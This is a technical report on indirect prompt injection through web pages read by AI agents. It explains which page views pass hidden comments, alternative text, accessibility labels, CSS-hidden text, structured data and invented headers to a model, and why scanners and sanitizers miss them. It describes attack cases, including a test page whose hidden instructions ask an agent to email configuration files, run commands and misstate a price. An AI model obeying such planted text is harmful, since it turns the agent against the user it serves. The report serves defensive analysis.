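# Security threat models for web pages read by AI agents

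## What does an AI agent read when it opens a web page?

Web security deals with websites, the browsers that open them and the people who use them. It developed around two readers of a page, the person who looks at the finished page on a screen and the browser that parses and runs its code. A third kind of reader is the AI agent, a language model that reads content and acts through tools, for instance by clicking, filling in forms or sending requests. An agentic browser has such an agent built in to read pages and act for the user. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the examples of Perplexity's Comet, announced in July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which followed that October.

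Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, through which entry points and on what assumptions. For web pages, they usually assume without saying so that the reader is a person or a browser. That assumption fails for an AI agent, because the text that reaches the model can differ considerably from the page on the user's screen. How much it differs depends mainly on the format in which the agent's builder passes the page to the model.

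### From server response to rendered page

When a browser opens a web page, it sends a request to a server and receives a response. The response begins with headers, which give technical information such as the type and length of the content. The browser uses the headers but does not display them. The body follows the headers. For a web page, the body is HTML, which is text with tags that mark headings, paragraphs, links and images.

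Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* describes what Google's Chrome does next. The browser parses the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree that holds every element, attribute and piece of text. It repairs faulty markup instead of stopping with an error. Scripts on the page can then rewrite the tree, so it may no longer match what the server sent. Next, the browser works out each element's style from CSS, the language that sets colour, size and position, and builds a layout tree with the coordinates of every box. It uses the layout tree to paint the page and turn it into pixels.

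The text in a page's document tree can differ from the text on the screen. An element with the CSS setting `display: none` stays in the document tree but has no place in the layout tree, so it does not appear on the screen. CSS can also insert words that appear on the screen but are not in the document tree. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, defines content as visible if making it fully transparent would change any pixel that the user can see or scroll to. Very pale grey text on white meets this definition, though hardly anyone would notice it.

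In an invented example, a shop page offers an electric kettle for sale. The seller has written a product description and uploaded photographs, each with alternative text (a written description for people who cannot see the image). Customers have added reviews. The shop's developers have left an HTML comment, which is a note in the code that browsers do not display, and delivery terms that CSS hides until the buyer clicks to show them. The page also contains an advertisement in a frame, which is a separate page from another server that the browser shows inside the first one. At least four parties have therefore put text on the page, and a person looking at it sees only some of that text.

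### Why page text can act as an instruction

The language model in an AI agent receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content of the page as one sequence of text, which it extends one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nothing in this mechanism separates the instructions from the material they apply to.

In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets user data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent guarantee, because inside the model there is only the next token to predict. Developers can lower the risk by training a model to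 rank its instructions above anything in the data, or by marking the page content as data. But in his view the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data, so the problem may never go away as SQL injection could. His argument rests on how the models work, and it implies only that a model is not guaranteed to ignore instructions on a page, not that it will obey any given one.

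The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early discussion mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker never touches the system. The paper called this indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content an AI system will read, written so that the system takes it as an instruction. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the application. The part of a page or response that holds such text is its carrier. On the shop page, the carrier could be a customer review, the comment or the hidden block.

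Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They tested Bing Chat, a chatbot that could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and found that instructions on the page affected it even when the user could not see them. They also listed emails and text that a user copies and pastes as delivery routes, and described threats ranging from data theft and fraud to slanted summaries. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on real products but did not measure how often it succeeded.

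### The four page views

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent as a loop. The model receives the current page and picks an action, then the browser carries out the action and returns the changed page. This repeats until the model judges the task complete. The page view is the form in which the model receives the page at each step. Builders use four page views: plain text, markup, the accessibility tree and the screenshot.

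Plain text is the simplest format to make. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, produced it with BeautifulSoup, a programming library that strips the tags out of HTML and leaves the words in the order they appear in the code. Stripping normally also removes comments and attributes, the extra values inside a tag, where alternative text is stored. It removes all the styling too, and the program doesn't work out what CSS would hide, so the kettle's hidden delivery terms appear in the middle of the text as ordinary sentences. Plain text is short, takes little compute to process and works well enough for summaries, but it gives an agent nothing to click on.

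Markup keeps the page's structure. Its fullest form is the HTML itself, with tags, attributes, scripts and comments, either as the server sent it or as the browser writes out the document tree after scripts have run. Khodayari and colleagues also tested a longer variant, the raw response, which includes the headers. HTML is long. Vardanyan, who runs a browser agent commercially, shows a single form field for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) took 52 snapshots of real websites, and 42 percent of the HTML versions exceeded the 128,000-token limit of the model they used, GPT-4o. Some newer models accept a million tokens, but long inputs still cost money and irrelevant text still makes the model's task harder.

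Builders therefore shorten the page before the model reads it. Schiepanski and Piël's method merges nested elements, discards attributes that score low for relevance and cuts the least central sentences from long passages, which brought the average page down to about a sixth of GPT-4o's limit. Others convert the page to Markdown, which keeps headings, links and lists but drops most other markup. Alternative text for images usually survives the conversion because Markdown has syntax for it, but HTML comments usually do not. These steps are not designed as security filters, but they determine which planted text reaches the model.

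Browsers derive the accessibility tree from the document tree for assistive technologies such as screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users (Mozilla's MDN, *Accessibility tree*). Each object has a name, a description, a role (button, link, heading) and a state, such as checked or unchecked. Agents receive the tree as indented text. Playwright's *Snapshots* documents the format for a widely used browser-control tool, in which every element has a short reference code. To click or type into an element, the model gives its code.

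The accessibility tree is attractive because it is much shorter than the page's HTML. In Vardanyan's example, a weight field shrinks from 100 lines of HTML to two. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, the tree averaged 6,720 tokens a step, compared with 56,653 for the HTML. According to Cloudflare's *Playwright MCP*, the tree also works with models that lack vision and avoids the ambiguity of screenshots. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) uses the tree because the same page yields the same input every time.

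The accessibility tree does not exactly match what a person sees on the screen. According to MDN's *ARIA*, it leaves out elements that CSS hides with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, as the screen does. But W3C gives the example of a heading positioned far off the edge of the screen, which nobody can see but which is still in the tree. In another W3C example, a hidden heading is left out, but its words appear in the tree as the label of a different, visible heading. Developers can also remove an element from the tree while leaving it visible on the screen.

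Sloppy markup causes further gaps in the tree. Vardanyan reports that some well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons, and that some dialogs cover other elements without the tree showing it. Drawing and spreadsheet applications such as Figma and Google Sheets draw most of their interface on a canvas, and the tree does not list the canvas's contents.

Two builders who choose the tree may still pass on different text. The test system in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) keeps only visible, clickable elements and limits the whole input to 26,000 tokens by replacing the oldest steps with a short summary. Taken literally, that filter would keep the kettle's "buy" button and remove most of the reviews. The sample tree in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that shows one wiki page in three views, also includes paragraphs and loose text.

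A screenshot is an image of the rendered page and, of the four views, the closest to what a person sees. It leaves out comments, headers and hidden blocks but includes frames, canvas drawings and words inside photographs. It also takes little compute, because model providers shrink images before the model processes them. Shrinking makes models less precise, and Vardanyan found that they often miss small targets such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. Many builders therefore draw numbered boxes around the clickable elements and let the model answer with a number, which works until the boxes overlap.

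These numbered screenshots usually come with a text list of the numbered elements, and the list may matter more than the picture. In Schiepanski and Piël's test, the model picked the right elements 67 percent of the time with both the image and the list, and 62 percent with the list alone. That difference is too small to mean much on 52 snapshots. An agent described as working from screenshots can therefore also be reading page text.

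### Which view builders choose

Research agents differ in what they read. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites MindAct, which takes filtered HTML; AgentOccam, which takes accessibility trees; and UI-TARS, which takes screenshots. Commercial developers tend to combine these inputs. Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds screenshots for elements that the accessibility tree does not expose, and Vardanyan's agent combines the two in a similar way. Outsiders have to guess what closed products read. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, written for site owners, states that Atlas interprets pages through the labels and roles made for screen readers. Vardanyan tested Atlas in October 2025, watched it struggle with calendars, and concluded that it behaved like an agent working from screenshots. Both accounts could be right if Atlas uses screenshots as well as those labels and roles.

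The preference for short views may not last. Enomoto and colleagues tested the same models with different page views on 330 workplace tasks, such as ordering items and filling in forms. GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting completed 55.8 percent with the accessibility tree and 73.3 percent with HTML, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52.4 to 67.0 percent. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 46.4 to 27.6 percent. The likely reason is that the stronger models could use the layout information in the HTML, such as which element lies on top of another, while the weaker one handled the longer input poorly and referred to elements that did not exist. This is one benchmark on one company's software, and HTML used about eight times as many tokens. But newer models have since overtaken all of these, and if the pattern holds, builders have a reason to give their best agents HTML, the view that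 contains the most text people don't see.

### The shop page in each view

The table applies when the builder takes plain text and HTML from the shop's own response, extracts the text without first applying the CSS, and takes a screenshot of the full page with the delivery terms still closed. "Person" means someone looking at the screen. What a blind customer gets from a screen reader is closer to the accessibility-tree column.

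| Part of the shop page | Person | Plain text | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and reviews | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seller's photographs | yes | no | address only | no | yes |
| Alternative text | no | no | yes | yes, as the image's name | no |
| HTML comment | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Block hidden by CSS | no | yes | yes | no, unless it labels another element | no |
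| Advertisement in a frame | yes | no | address only | depends on the tool | yes |

Only the description and reviews appear in every view. The hidden block is the oddest row because the simplest view includes it, while the more elaborate accessibility tree leaves it out. The frame follows the opposite pattern because its text belongs to a different document, so a program that fetches only the shop's HTML gets the frame's address but not the advertisement. Headers have no row because none of these views includes them, though a builder who passes on the raw response would add them.

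Chen and colleagues ran into these differences when they built a large set of pages with planted instructions, each in HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree and screenshot form. They kept a page only if the instruction appeared in all four versions. If it didn't, they moved the instruction elsewhere on the page and tried again, up to three times. Of the 48,092 pages from live websites that reached this stage, 33,561 passed. Conversion does not account for every failure, because the check also required a clean copy of each page to look harmless in all four versions.

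## What do web security scanners check, and who do they assume is reading?

Customer reviews appear in all four page views, so anyone who can post one can put text in front of almost any AI agent that opens the shop page. A reviewer could praise the kettle and then add, in plain words, that AI assistants should send the buyer to a different shop. Several ordinary defences stand between that review and an agent. The shop's developers probably run a scanner, an automated tool that checks web pages or applications for vulnerabilities or malicious content. Their software cleans up what customers submit, and their server restricts which scripts browsers may run. Browser makers also keep lists of dangerous sites.

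The review passes all of these checks, even though they work as intended. Their designers had other readers in mind: a program that executes what it reads, a person the page might deceive, or an attacker searching the page for useful information.

### Active scans

A traditional vulnerability scanner first crawls the site, following links, logging in if the tester has supplied an account, and listing every form and address that accepts input. It then sends test inputs to each and examines the responses. Traditional scanners match patterns and known signatures and cannot "read" a page to work out its purpose, according to *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a guide from PortSwigger, which sells scanners.

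Pattern matching is enough here because these attacks leave signs that a program can recognise. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker runs their own script in other people's browsers. To test for this, the scanner submits a harmless script with a unique label and checks whether the site returns it in a form that a browser would run. Some scanners load the page in a real browser to see whether the script runs. For SQL injection, the scanner can submit a stray quotation mark and look for a database error in the response. If the site hides its errors, the scanner can submit a command that makes the database wait five seconds. If a page that usually loads in a fraction of a second then takes five seconds, the site has probably passed the command to the database.

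All of these tests assume that the reader is a program that executes its input, such as a browser's script engine or a database. Such a program follows a fixed grammar, so the same input nearly always has the same effect, and a scanner can report a vulnerability after one clear sign. The planted review produces no such sign, because the shop's server stores and returns the text as it should, and any effect occurs later, in someone else's agent. To test for it in the same way, a scanner would have to let an agent read the page and observe what the agent did. Even then, a single run would show little, because the same agent may obey the review on one visit and not on the next.

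### Passive checks

A passive check examines the pages and headers that pass between a site and a browser, without sending test input. *Passive Scan Rules* documents more than 40 such checks in ZAP, a widely used free scanner.

Many scanner checks concern what the server tells the browser to do. The scanner ZAP raises an alert if a cookie lacks the flag that keeps scripts from reading it, if a secure page sends a form over an unencrypted connection, or if a page loads an outside script without a fingerprint for the browser to verify. These weaknesses could let an attacker steal a login or substitute their own code, and the assumed reader is the browser.

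ZAP also looks for forms without an anti-forgery token, a random value that shows that a request came from the site's own page. Without it, another website could make a customer's browser submit the form without the customer noticing. The token doesn't stop a misled agent, because an agent that presses the shop's real button sends the real token, whether or not the user wanted the request.

Another group of rules checks for leaks, such as error messages, password hashes, internal network addresses and software version numbers. Here the reader is an attacker who studies the page to prepare a later attack. In the planted review, by contrast, the text is hostile and the reader is the victim.

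The leak rules depend on rigid formats. For personal data, ZAP currently reports only numbers that look like payment cards and pass the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic test that real card numbers satisfy. At its medium and high settings, it searches the visible text and scripts of an HTML page but not the entire response. Even these strict formats cause false alarms. For example, a long string of numbers separated by dots can trigger the rule for internal network addresses if its last four numbers resemble one. A request to an AI assistant has no checksum or fixed format, so these rules have nothing to match.

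### Comments and metadata

Scanners do check some parts of a page that people don't see. Security testers have long searched HTML comments. The *Web Security Testing Guide* (*WSTG*) from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, includes a test in which testers review comments and metadata for internal information that an attacker could use.

Scanners automate part of that review. ZAP has an alert for "suspicious comments", and in its documentation's example, the word FIXME, a programmer's reminder, triggers the alert on a comment that mentions a cookie granting administrator access. ZAP's developers still maintain this rule, and the *Passive scanner rules Add-on Changelog* records changes to it in March 2026. A separate, experimental ZAP script covers file names, old links and discarded code. *Information Disclosure*, from the documentation of another scanner, Escape, lists passwords, access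 keys and details of internal architecture.

A scanner would therefore search the HTML comment on the kettle page only for secrets. If the reviewer's instruction were in that comment, ZAP would flag it only if it contained one of the listed words. The alert would warn of leaked information at the lowest risk level, "informational". Users can extend the word list, so a security team could add phrases common in planted instructions. The scanner would then find those phrases in comments but miss rewordings, and the rule does not cover reviews.

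### Malicious pages and phishing

Vulnerability scanners look for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit, whereas malicious-page detectors check whether the page itself is an attack. The simplest method is a list of known bad addresses that a browser checks before it opens a page. ZAP has a similar rule that raises an alert when a page loads a script from any of nine domains listed as compromised script hosts. Other detectors open a suspect page in an isolated browser and watch for an unwanted download or an attempt to exploit the browser. Here too, the assumed reader is a program that executes code.

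Phishing detectors are designed for pages read by people. A phishing page imitates a bank or an email provider to collect passwords, so detectors look for a mismatch between the brand on the page and the owner of the address, for newly registered domains, and for forms that ask for passwords or card details. Some also analyse the wording, which makes them the closest existing tools to a check for planted instructions, but they look for wording that would alarm or reassure a person. The kettle review imitates nobody, asks for no password and appears on a real shop's own domain. Even if someone reported the review, a blocklist would be a poor remedy because it would block the whole page for every customer.

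### HTML sanitizers

Some shops let customers use bold type, lists or links in their reviews, which means accepting HTML from strangers. A sanitizer parses that HTML, removes what could be dangerous and passes on the rest. Cure53's *DOMPurify*, started in 2014, is a widely used sanitizer library for preventing XSS. DOMPurify inspired the Sanitizer API, a similar tool now built into many browsers.

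The Web Platform Incubator Community Group's *HTML Sanitizer API*, a draft specification, describes how a browser sanitizes HTML. The browser turns the submitted HTML into a tree and visits each node. It removes comments unless the developer has chosen to keep them. It checks each element, and then the element's attributes, against lists of what is permitted. When it reaches text, it moves to the next node without examining the words. The draft uses "unsafe" only for content that will execute JavaScript when a developer inserts it into the page.

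Under its default settings, DOMPurify returns submitted text unchanged, without parsing it, if the text contains no `<` character. The kettle review contains none, so DOMPurify returns it exactly as the reviewer typed it.

Whether less visible carriers are removed depends on the product and its settings. The last column of the table applies when a developer creates a sanitizer from an empty configuration and passes it to the browser's safe insertion method. MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration* warns that a custom sanitizer removes only what could cause XSS, and MDN shows that an empty configuration keeps comments and data attributes.

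| Part of the submitted HTML | DOMPurify, default | Sanitizer API draft, default | Sanitizer API draft, empty configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | kept | kept | kept |
| Comment | removed | removed | kept |
| Image with alternative text | kept | removed | kept |
| `title` attribute (pop-up text) | kept | kept | kept |
| `data-*` attributes (values for scripts) | kept | removed | kept |
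| `aria-*` attributes (labels for screen readers) | kept | removed | kept |
| `style` attribute (CSS for one element) | kept | removed | kept |

Under both sets of defaults, a customer cannot plant an instruction in an HTML comment through the review form. Comments written by the shop's developers or their plug-ins could still contain one, because they do not pass through the sanitizer. A reviewer can also put instructions in other content that DOMPurify keeps, including alternative text and paragraphs with styling that can hide them from people. DOMPurify treats attributes such as `alt` and `title` as inert, so it does not check their values for dangerous addresses as it does with other attributes. When it removes a forbidden tag, it usually keeps the text inside, except for certain tags, such as `script` and `style`.

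The browser's stricter defaults also let hidden text through. They permit SVG, a drawing format, including its `desc` and `metadata` elements, whose text browsers do not display. A shop that needs neither drawings nor styling in its reviews can turn off both in Cure53's library with two settings. That would reduce the hidden content a customer can submit but would not affect instructions in the visible text.

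These defaults make sense for the harms that the designers considered. Alternative text cannot run code, and blind customers need it. The designers did not think only of scripts, either. According to MDN, the default configuration also removes items that could serve clickjacking, in which a disguised page element tricks a person into clicking, or spoofing. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, the part of the HTML Standard that now covers sanitizing, lists four problems that the API cannot prevent:

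- XSS that arises on the server
- markup that confuses a page's scripts by reusing their names
- harmless-looking markup that a site's existing code turns into a script
- markup that changes its structure when a browser parses it a second time

All four concern the way software processes markup, and the list does not mention text that a reader might obey.

### Content security policy

A content security policy is a header or page tag that lists the sources from which the browser may load scripts, images, frames and other material. If an attacker gets a script past the sanitizer, the browser can still refuse to run it if the policy doesn't allow it. One part of the policy, `frame-ancestors`, protects people from clickjacking by limiting which sites may display the page inside a frame. ZAP has one rule that checks whether a policy exists and another that analyses it for weaknesses. If a page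 has several policies, the second rule treats a resource as allowed only if every policy allows it, as browsers do.

The policy never applies to the review text, because the text arrives in the HTML from the shop's own server and contains nothing to load or run. An agent that downloads HTML without a browser does not enforce the policy at all. An agent inside a browser gets some benefit, because a strict policy can stop the page's scripts from contacting unknown servers and limit where the page's forms send data. But the policy does not stop the agent from opening a new tab at an address it found in the review.

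### Why escaping does not neutralise a sentence

A shop that allows no formatting in its reviews can use escaping, an older and simpler defence. The browser treats `<` as the possible start of a tag, so escaping replaces it with the code `&lt;`, which the browser displays as "<" without starting a tag. Quotation marks inside attribute values must also be escaped, because an unescaped one would end the value early and let the attacker add new attributes.

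Escaping works because HTML has a fixed grammar, so programmers know which characters can make the parser switch from text to code at each place in a page. Once they have escaped those characters correctly, the parser treats every customer review as text, however malicious its author. English has no character that turns a description into an instruction, so escaping has nothing to replace. A request to visit another shop uses the same letters and spaces as a remark about delivery.

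Encoding the text does not help either, because a language model can often decode it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a case in which the chatbot DeepSeek received text in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decoded the text and output a frame with a script inside. The web application displayed this output as HTML, and the script ran in the user's browser.

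McHugh and colleagues, whose company holds a patent on defences against prompt injection, present the case as a failure of traditional XSS protection, but they also report that the application did not check the model's output for XSS. Both sanitizers in the table remove such frames by default and would have stopped the script. The case is better evidence that models can undo an encoding than that sanitizers don't work.

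A developer can also separate text from commands by quoting it, placing the review between two markers and telling the model that everything between them is a customer's opinion. An attacker may try to imitate the closing marker, but the developer can prevent that with ordinary escaping because the marker has a fixed form. The sentence inside still reaches the model. As David C argued, such markers can make the model less likely to obey it but cannot rule that out.

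A filter that instead deleted every sentence telling the reader to do something would remove a lot from a shop page, including the seller's warning not to immerse the product's base in water, the order form's instruction to enter a postcode, and customers' advice to get the larger model. An agent needs some of these sentences to do its work. Whether one of them is hostile depends on who wrote it, whom they were addressing and what the user wanted, and the text alone does not contain that information.

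### Is the page at fault?

A web developer could reasonably object that the shop page has no flaw, because it does what its developers intended, runs no foreign script and harms no human reader. The agent's builder chose to give a model both untrusted text and the power to act. Fixing the agent would protect its users on every site, while site owners would have to filter millions of sites separately, without knowing which view of the page each agent uses.

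PortSwigger advises operators of scanners that use AI, which are themselves agents, to assume that planted text can take over the model's reasoning. It therefore recommends giving the scanner only the permissions that the current test requires, using separate test accounts, and enforcing access rules on the server instead of relying on the model to refuse.

The objection is right that the main defence has to be in the agent, which must withstand hostile text because an attacker who owns a website will not filter their own pages. The objection is weaker for sites that publish other people's words. XSS also depends on a reader that acts on what it receives, since the browser cannot distinguish a stranger's script from the site's own code and runs both. Site owners still accept that they must keep such scripts away from their visitors. Many also remove spam, scams and links to malware, which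 work by deceiving people.

The shop's database also records that the seller wrote the description and a stranger wrote the review. An agent may lack this information, because the two may run together when the page reaches it as plain text. The shop can clearly label the author of each part, check new reviews before publishing them, and refuse styling that hides text. None of these measures is nearly as reliable as correct escaping is against scripts. If sites do owe agents some protection, it will resemble spam moderation, where some bad content always gets through, more than XSS prevention, where developers treat a single failure as a bug to fix.

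## Why do hidden elements, alternative text and comments go unchecked?

A moderator can catch the kettle review because it appears on the page. Much of the text in a shop page's code is never displayed, so a moderator doesn't see it. Developers usually include it because a browser, screen reader or search engine needs it. The people and programs that review this text check whether it serves that purpose, and hardly anyone looks for instructions to AI agents.

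The table lists the main carriers. "HTML" means the markup itself, not a Markdown conversion.

| Carrier | Ordinary purpose | Who can usually write to it | Page views that pass it to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | developers' notes | developers, plug-ins | HTML |
| Text that CSS does not display | closed menus, layouts for other screen sizes | developers, plug-ins, customers who may style their reviews | plain text, HTML |
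| Text that is tiny, off-screen, covered or in the background colour | text for screen readers, visual effects | developers, plug-ins, customers who may style their reviews | plain text, HTML, usually the accessibility tree |
| Alternative text | describing images to blind users | sellers, authoring tools, customers who may post images | HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree |
| `aria-*` labels | naming buttons and fields for screen readers | developers, customers if the sanitizer keeps the labels | HTML, accessibility tree |
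| `data-*` attributes | values for the page's scripts | developers, plug-ins, customers if the sanitizer keeps the attributes | HTML |
| Metadata and structured data | search results, link previews | developers, plug-ins, indirectly sellers and customers | HTML |
| HTTP headers | technical information for browsers | whoever runs the server or delivery network | none, unless the builder passes on the raw response |
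| WebMCP tool descriptions | telling agents which actions a site offers | developers, any script running in the page | a separate list from the browser |

Outsiders can most easily add to the visible text. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents, lists comments, reviews and social media posts as places to add text, and advertisements as a way to add pictures containing words. Hidden elements, alternative text and HTML comments mostly belong to the site's owner. But the owner rarely knows everything they contain, because a shop page combines code from many suppliers and software copies customers' words from one part of the page to another.

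### Comments and data attributes

Security tools search comments for leaked secrets, not for instructions to AI agents. Code review misses many comments because third-party software adds them to the live page. An online shop's theme, review plug-in and analytics package, for example, may each add their own when the server builds the page, so a developer who reads only the shop's code never sees them.

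A longer list of suspicious words would be of limited help. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, and confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions to AI. Tutorials, source-code examples and script comments often contained the same phrases for harmless reasons.

The kettle's data attributes might hold a stock number, a price in pence or a block of settings. Developers invent these attributes, and no standard defines what their values should look like, so a scanner has nothing to compare a value with. A long English sentence would be unusual there, but a shop might store the text of a pop-up message that way.

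Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page advertising "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. The page hid the instructions in data attributes, several kinds of invisible text, and scripts that assembled the text after the page had loaded. A tool that cleaned only one of these places would have left the instructions in the others. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real advertisement checker.

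### Alternative text and accessibility labels

Automated accessibility checkers can detect whether an image has alternative text, but they are much less able to determine whether the text describes the image. Sighted staff seldom see this text. The accessibility chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, HTTP Archive's yearly survey of how websites are built, reports that about 8.5 percent of alternative texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because an authoring tool inserted the file name and nobody replaced it.

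A check for unusually long alternative text would catch some planted instructions. Only about 1 percent of images have alternative text of 100 characters or more. However, an attacker can write a shorter instruction, and the check would also penalise some of the most careful sites, because a good description of a chart may well exceed 100 characters.

Accessibility labels are even further from what people see, because a developer can use one to replace an element's visible name. A button that shows only a shopping basket needs a label such as "View basket". On desktop, 70 percent of the sites in the Almanac use the `aria-label` attribute, and about 28 percent of buttons take their name from it. HTTP Archive objects to the growing number of buttons with no matching visible text, because the mismatch can confuse people who use voice control. Labels that match nothing on the screen are too common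 for a security tool to treat them as suspicious.

Someone testing the shop with a mouse would never see a planted label, but an agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive it as the name of a button. *Not an A11y* (2026) includes an Android app that shows harmless content on the screen and has an added instruction only in the accessibility tree. The study concerns phone apps, but web pages can hide instructions in the same way.

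### Text that CSS hides

Software can detect most ways of hiding text. Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages they had found in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, and located the planted text. They checked whether CSS had switched off the element, whether the element or its letters had shrunk to a pixel or less, and whether it lay outside the visible area. They also compared the text's colour with the background and used the browser to check whether another element covered it.

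Some of these measurements also count text as hidden when people can read it. The researchers treated text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that the web's accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Plenty of readable small print in pale grey falls below that ratio.

A more serious difficulty is that honest developers hide text all the time. The kettle's delivery terms stay hidden until the buyer clicks. A page designed for phones and desktops may contain two menus and hide whichever doesn't suit the screen. Developers also add text for blind users that only a screen reader picks up, such as a fuller description of a link that reads "More". According to HTTP Archive, they usually hide it by moving it off the screen, clipping it or putting it in a box of zero size. The scam advertisement also used off-screen positioning and zero size, so a scanner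 that looks only at the CSS cannot distinguish its hidden text from text meant for screen readers.

The shared technique can also leave a gap in a shop's own defences. Suppose the shop forbids customers to style their reviews but lets them apply the page's existing CSS classes. If one of those classes visually hides text meant for screen readers, a customer could use it to hide a sentence from everyone who looks at the page.

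Hidden text is common on honest sites, for example in menus and other sections that open and close. The Almanac found `aria-expanded`, which marks such sections, on 40 percent of desktop sites and 38 percent of mobile ones. The true share of sites with hidden text is probably higher, since many menus lack the attribute and alternative layouts don't need it. The Almanac's figure for `aria-hidden`, about 66 percent of sites, is a worse guide because that attribute removes an element from the accessibility tree but usually leaves it on the screen, as with a decorative icon.

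A scanner that flagged any hidden text would therefore raise an alarm on roughly four in ten sites. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions to AI on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in their main collection. Their phrase list will have missed some hosts, but even if it missed 99 in 100, nearly every alarm would be false.

Search engines have policed hidden text for many years by judging its purpose. Google's spam policies for web search prohibit content placed "solely to manipulate search engines" where visitors cannot easily see it, such as white text on a white background, text behind an image, text moved off the screen and text of zero size. The policies permit sections that open and close, slideshows, tooltips and text that helps people who use screen readers.

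These examples cover much of what the scam advertisement did, but the policy exists to protect search rankings. A hidden request that shopping agents buy elsewhere manipulates the agent rather than search rankings, so it doesn't clearly meet the definition. The usual penalty is a lower ranking or removal from search results, which doesn't protect an agent already on the page. If a customer had planted the request, the shop would still receive the penalty.

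### Saxton's council page

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put instructions in several carriers at once to find out which ones would reach a model. On 15 September 2026 he briefly published a fake council page about bin collections. It gave the price of an annual subscription as £52, the price of a second bin as £40, and the collection days for each half of the district. It also contained six instructions to AI assistants, placed in:

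- an HTML comment
- a block that CSS did not display
- white text on a white background
- the alternative text of an image
- a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers
- a visible note addressed to AI assistants

Five of the six instructions were therefore invisible to a person. An agent that followed them all would write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell the user that the subscription was free.

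Saxton's extractor turned the page into plain text. It dropped the comment and the alternative text and passed on the other four instructions with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days. Judging by how the other page views work, HTML would have delivered all six instructions, the accessibility tree three (the white text, the alternative text and the visible note), and a screenshot only the note.

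Saxton then asked his system about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like one of his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the system answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

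The extraction result is the more reliable of the two, because this kind of extractor processes a given page the same way every time. But it doesn't hold for all products. The security company Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation* describes a test in which some assistants ran the page's scripts, applied its stylesheets and removed hidden elements. The assistants differed considerably, so a site owner cannot assume that hidden text will reach an agent or that it won't.

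The refusals are weaker evidence because one person tested one page on one home system, by three routes. An agent that obeyed such a page half the time would still refuse all three times in one test out of eight. Each hiding place also held a different request, so if the system had obeyed one, nobody could have told whether the hiding place or the request made the difference. Saxton doesn't rely on the refusals. Once any part of his system has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run.

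### Metadata, structured data and headers

Structured data is meant for software. On the shop page, it is a block of code that repeats the kettle's name, price and rating for search engines in a fixed format, often JSON-LD. Validators check that the required fields are present and that the price is a number, but a product description can be any text, so one containing an instruction passes validation. The block's invisibility isn't suspicious either, because structured data isn't meant to be shown to people.

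Shop software often fills this block automatically from its database, including the seller's description and sometimes customer reviews. Text from a reviewer who can only write plain text may therefore end up in a second carrier without any special technique. If a moderator later deletes the review, the copy should disappear too, but only if the software rebuilds the block.

Metadata tags describe the page as a whole. Some supply the short summary in search results, and OpenGraph tags supply the title and picture that chat and social media apps show when someone shares a link. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in OpenGraph tags and pointed out that other services collect and reuse this text. An agent that reads a group chat could receive the instruction from the link preview without opening the page. People in the chat might also see part of it, but the shop's moderators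 would not. The researchers also found tags explicitly named for language models, such as `llm-directive`.

HTTP headers are harder for outsiders to change, because normally only the site's operator or the companies that deliver its pages set them. Scanners check known headers, such as those controlling cookies or the content security policy, and are unlikely to examine one that a site has invented. Khodayari and colleagues found about half of all their confirmed instructions in invented headers with names such as `X-AI` and `X-LLM`. None of the four usual page views includes headers.

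Headers are also the easiest of these carriers to check. The team had to examine matches in page text to exclude tutorials and quotations, but accepted every match in a header because standard web protocols don't use such phrases. An operator could similarly set an alert for any unfamiliar header that contains a sentence.

Checking only the shop page would miss a few other files that the team found in use. Crawlers read `sitemap.xml` to find a site's pages, and researchers read `security.txt` to find out where to report a vulnerability. Both files can contain instructions, and neither is part of a particular page.

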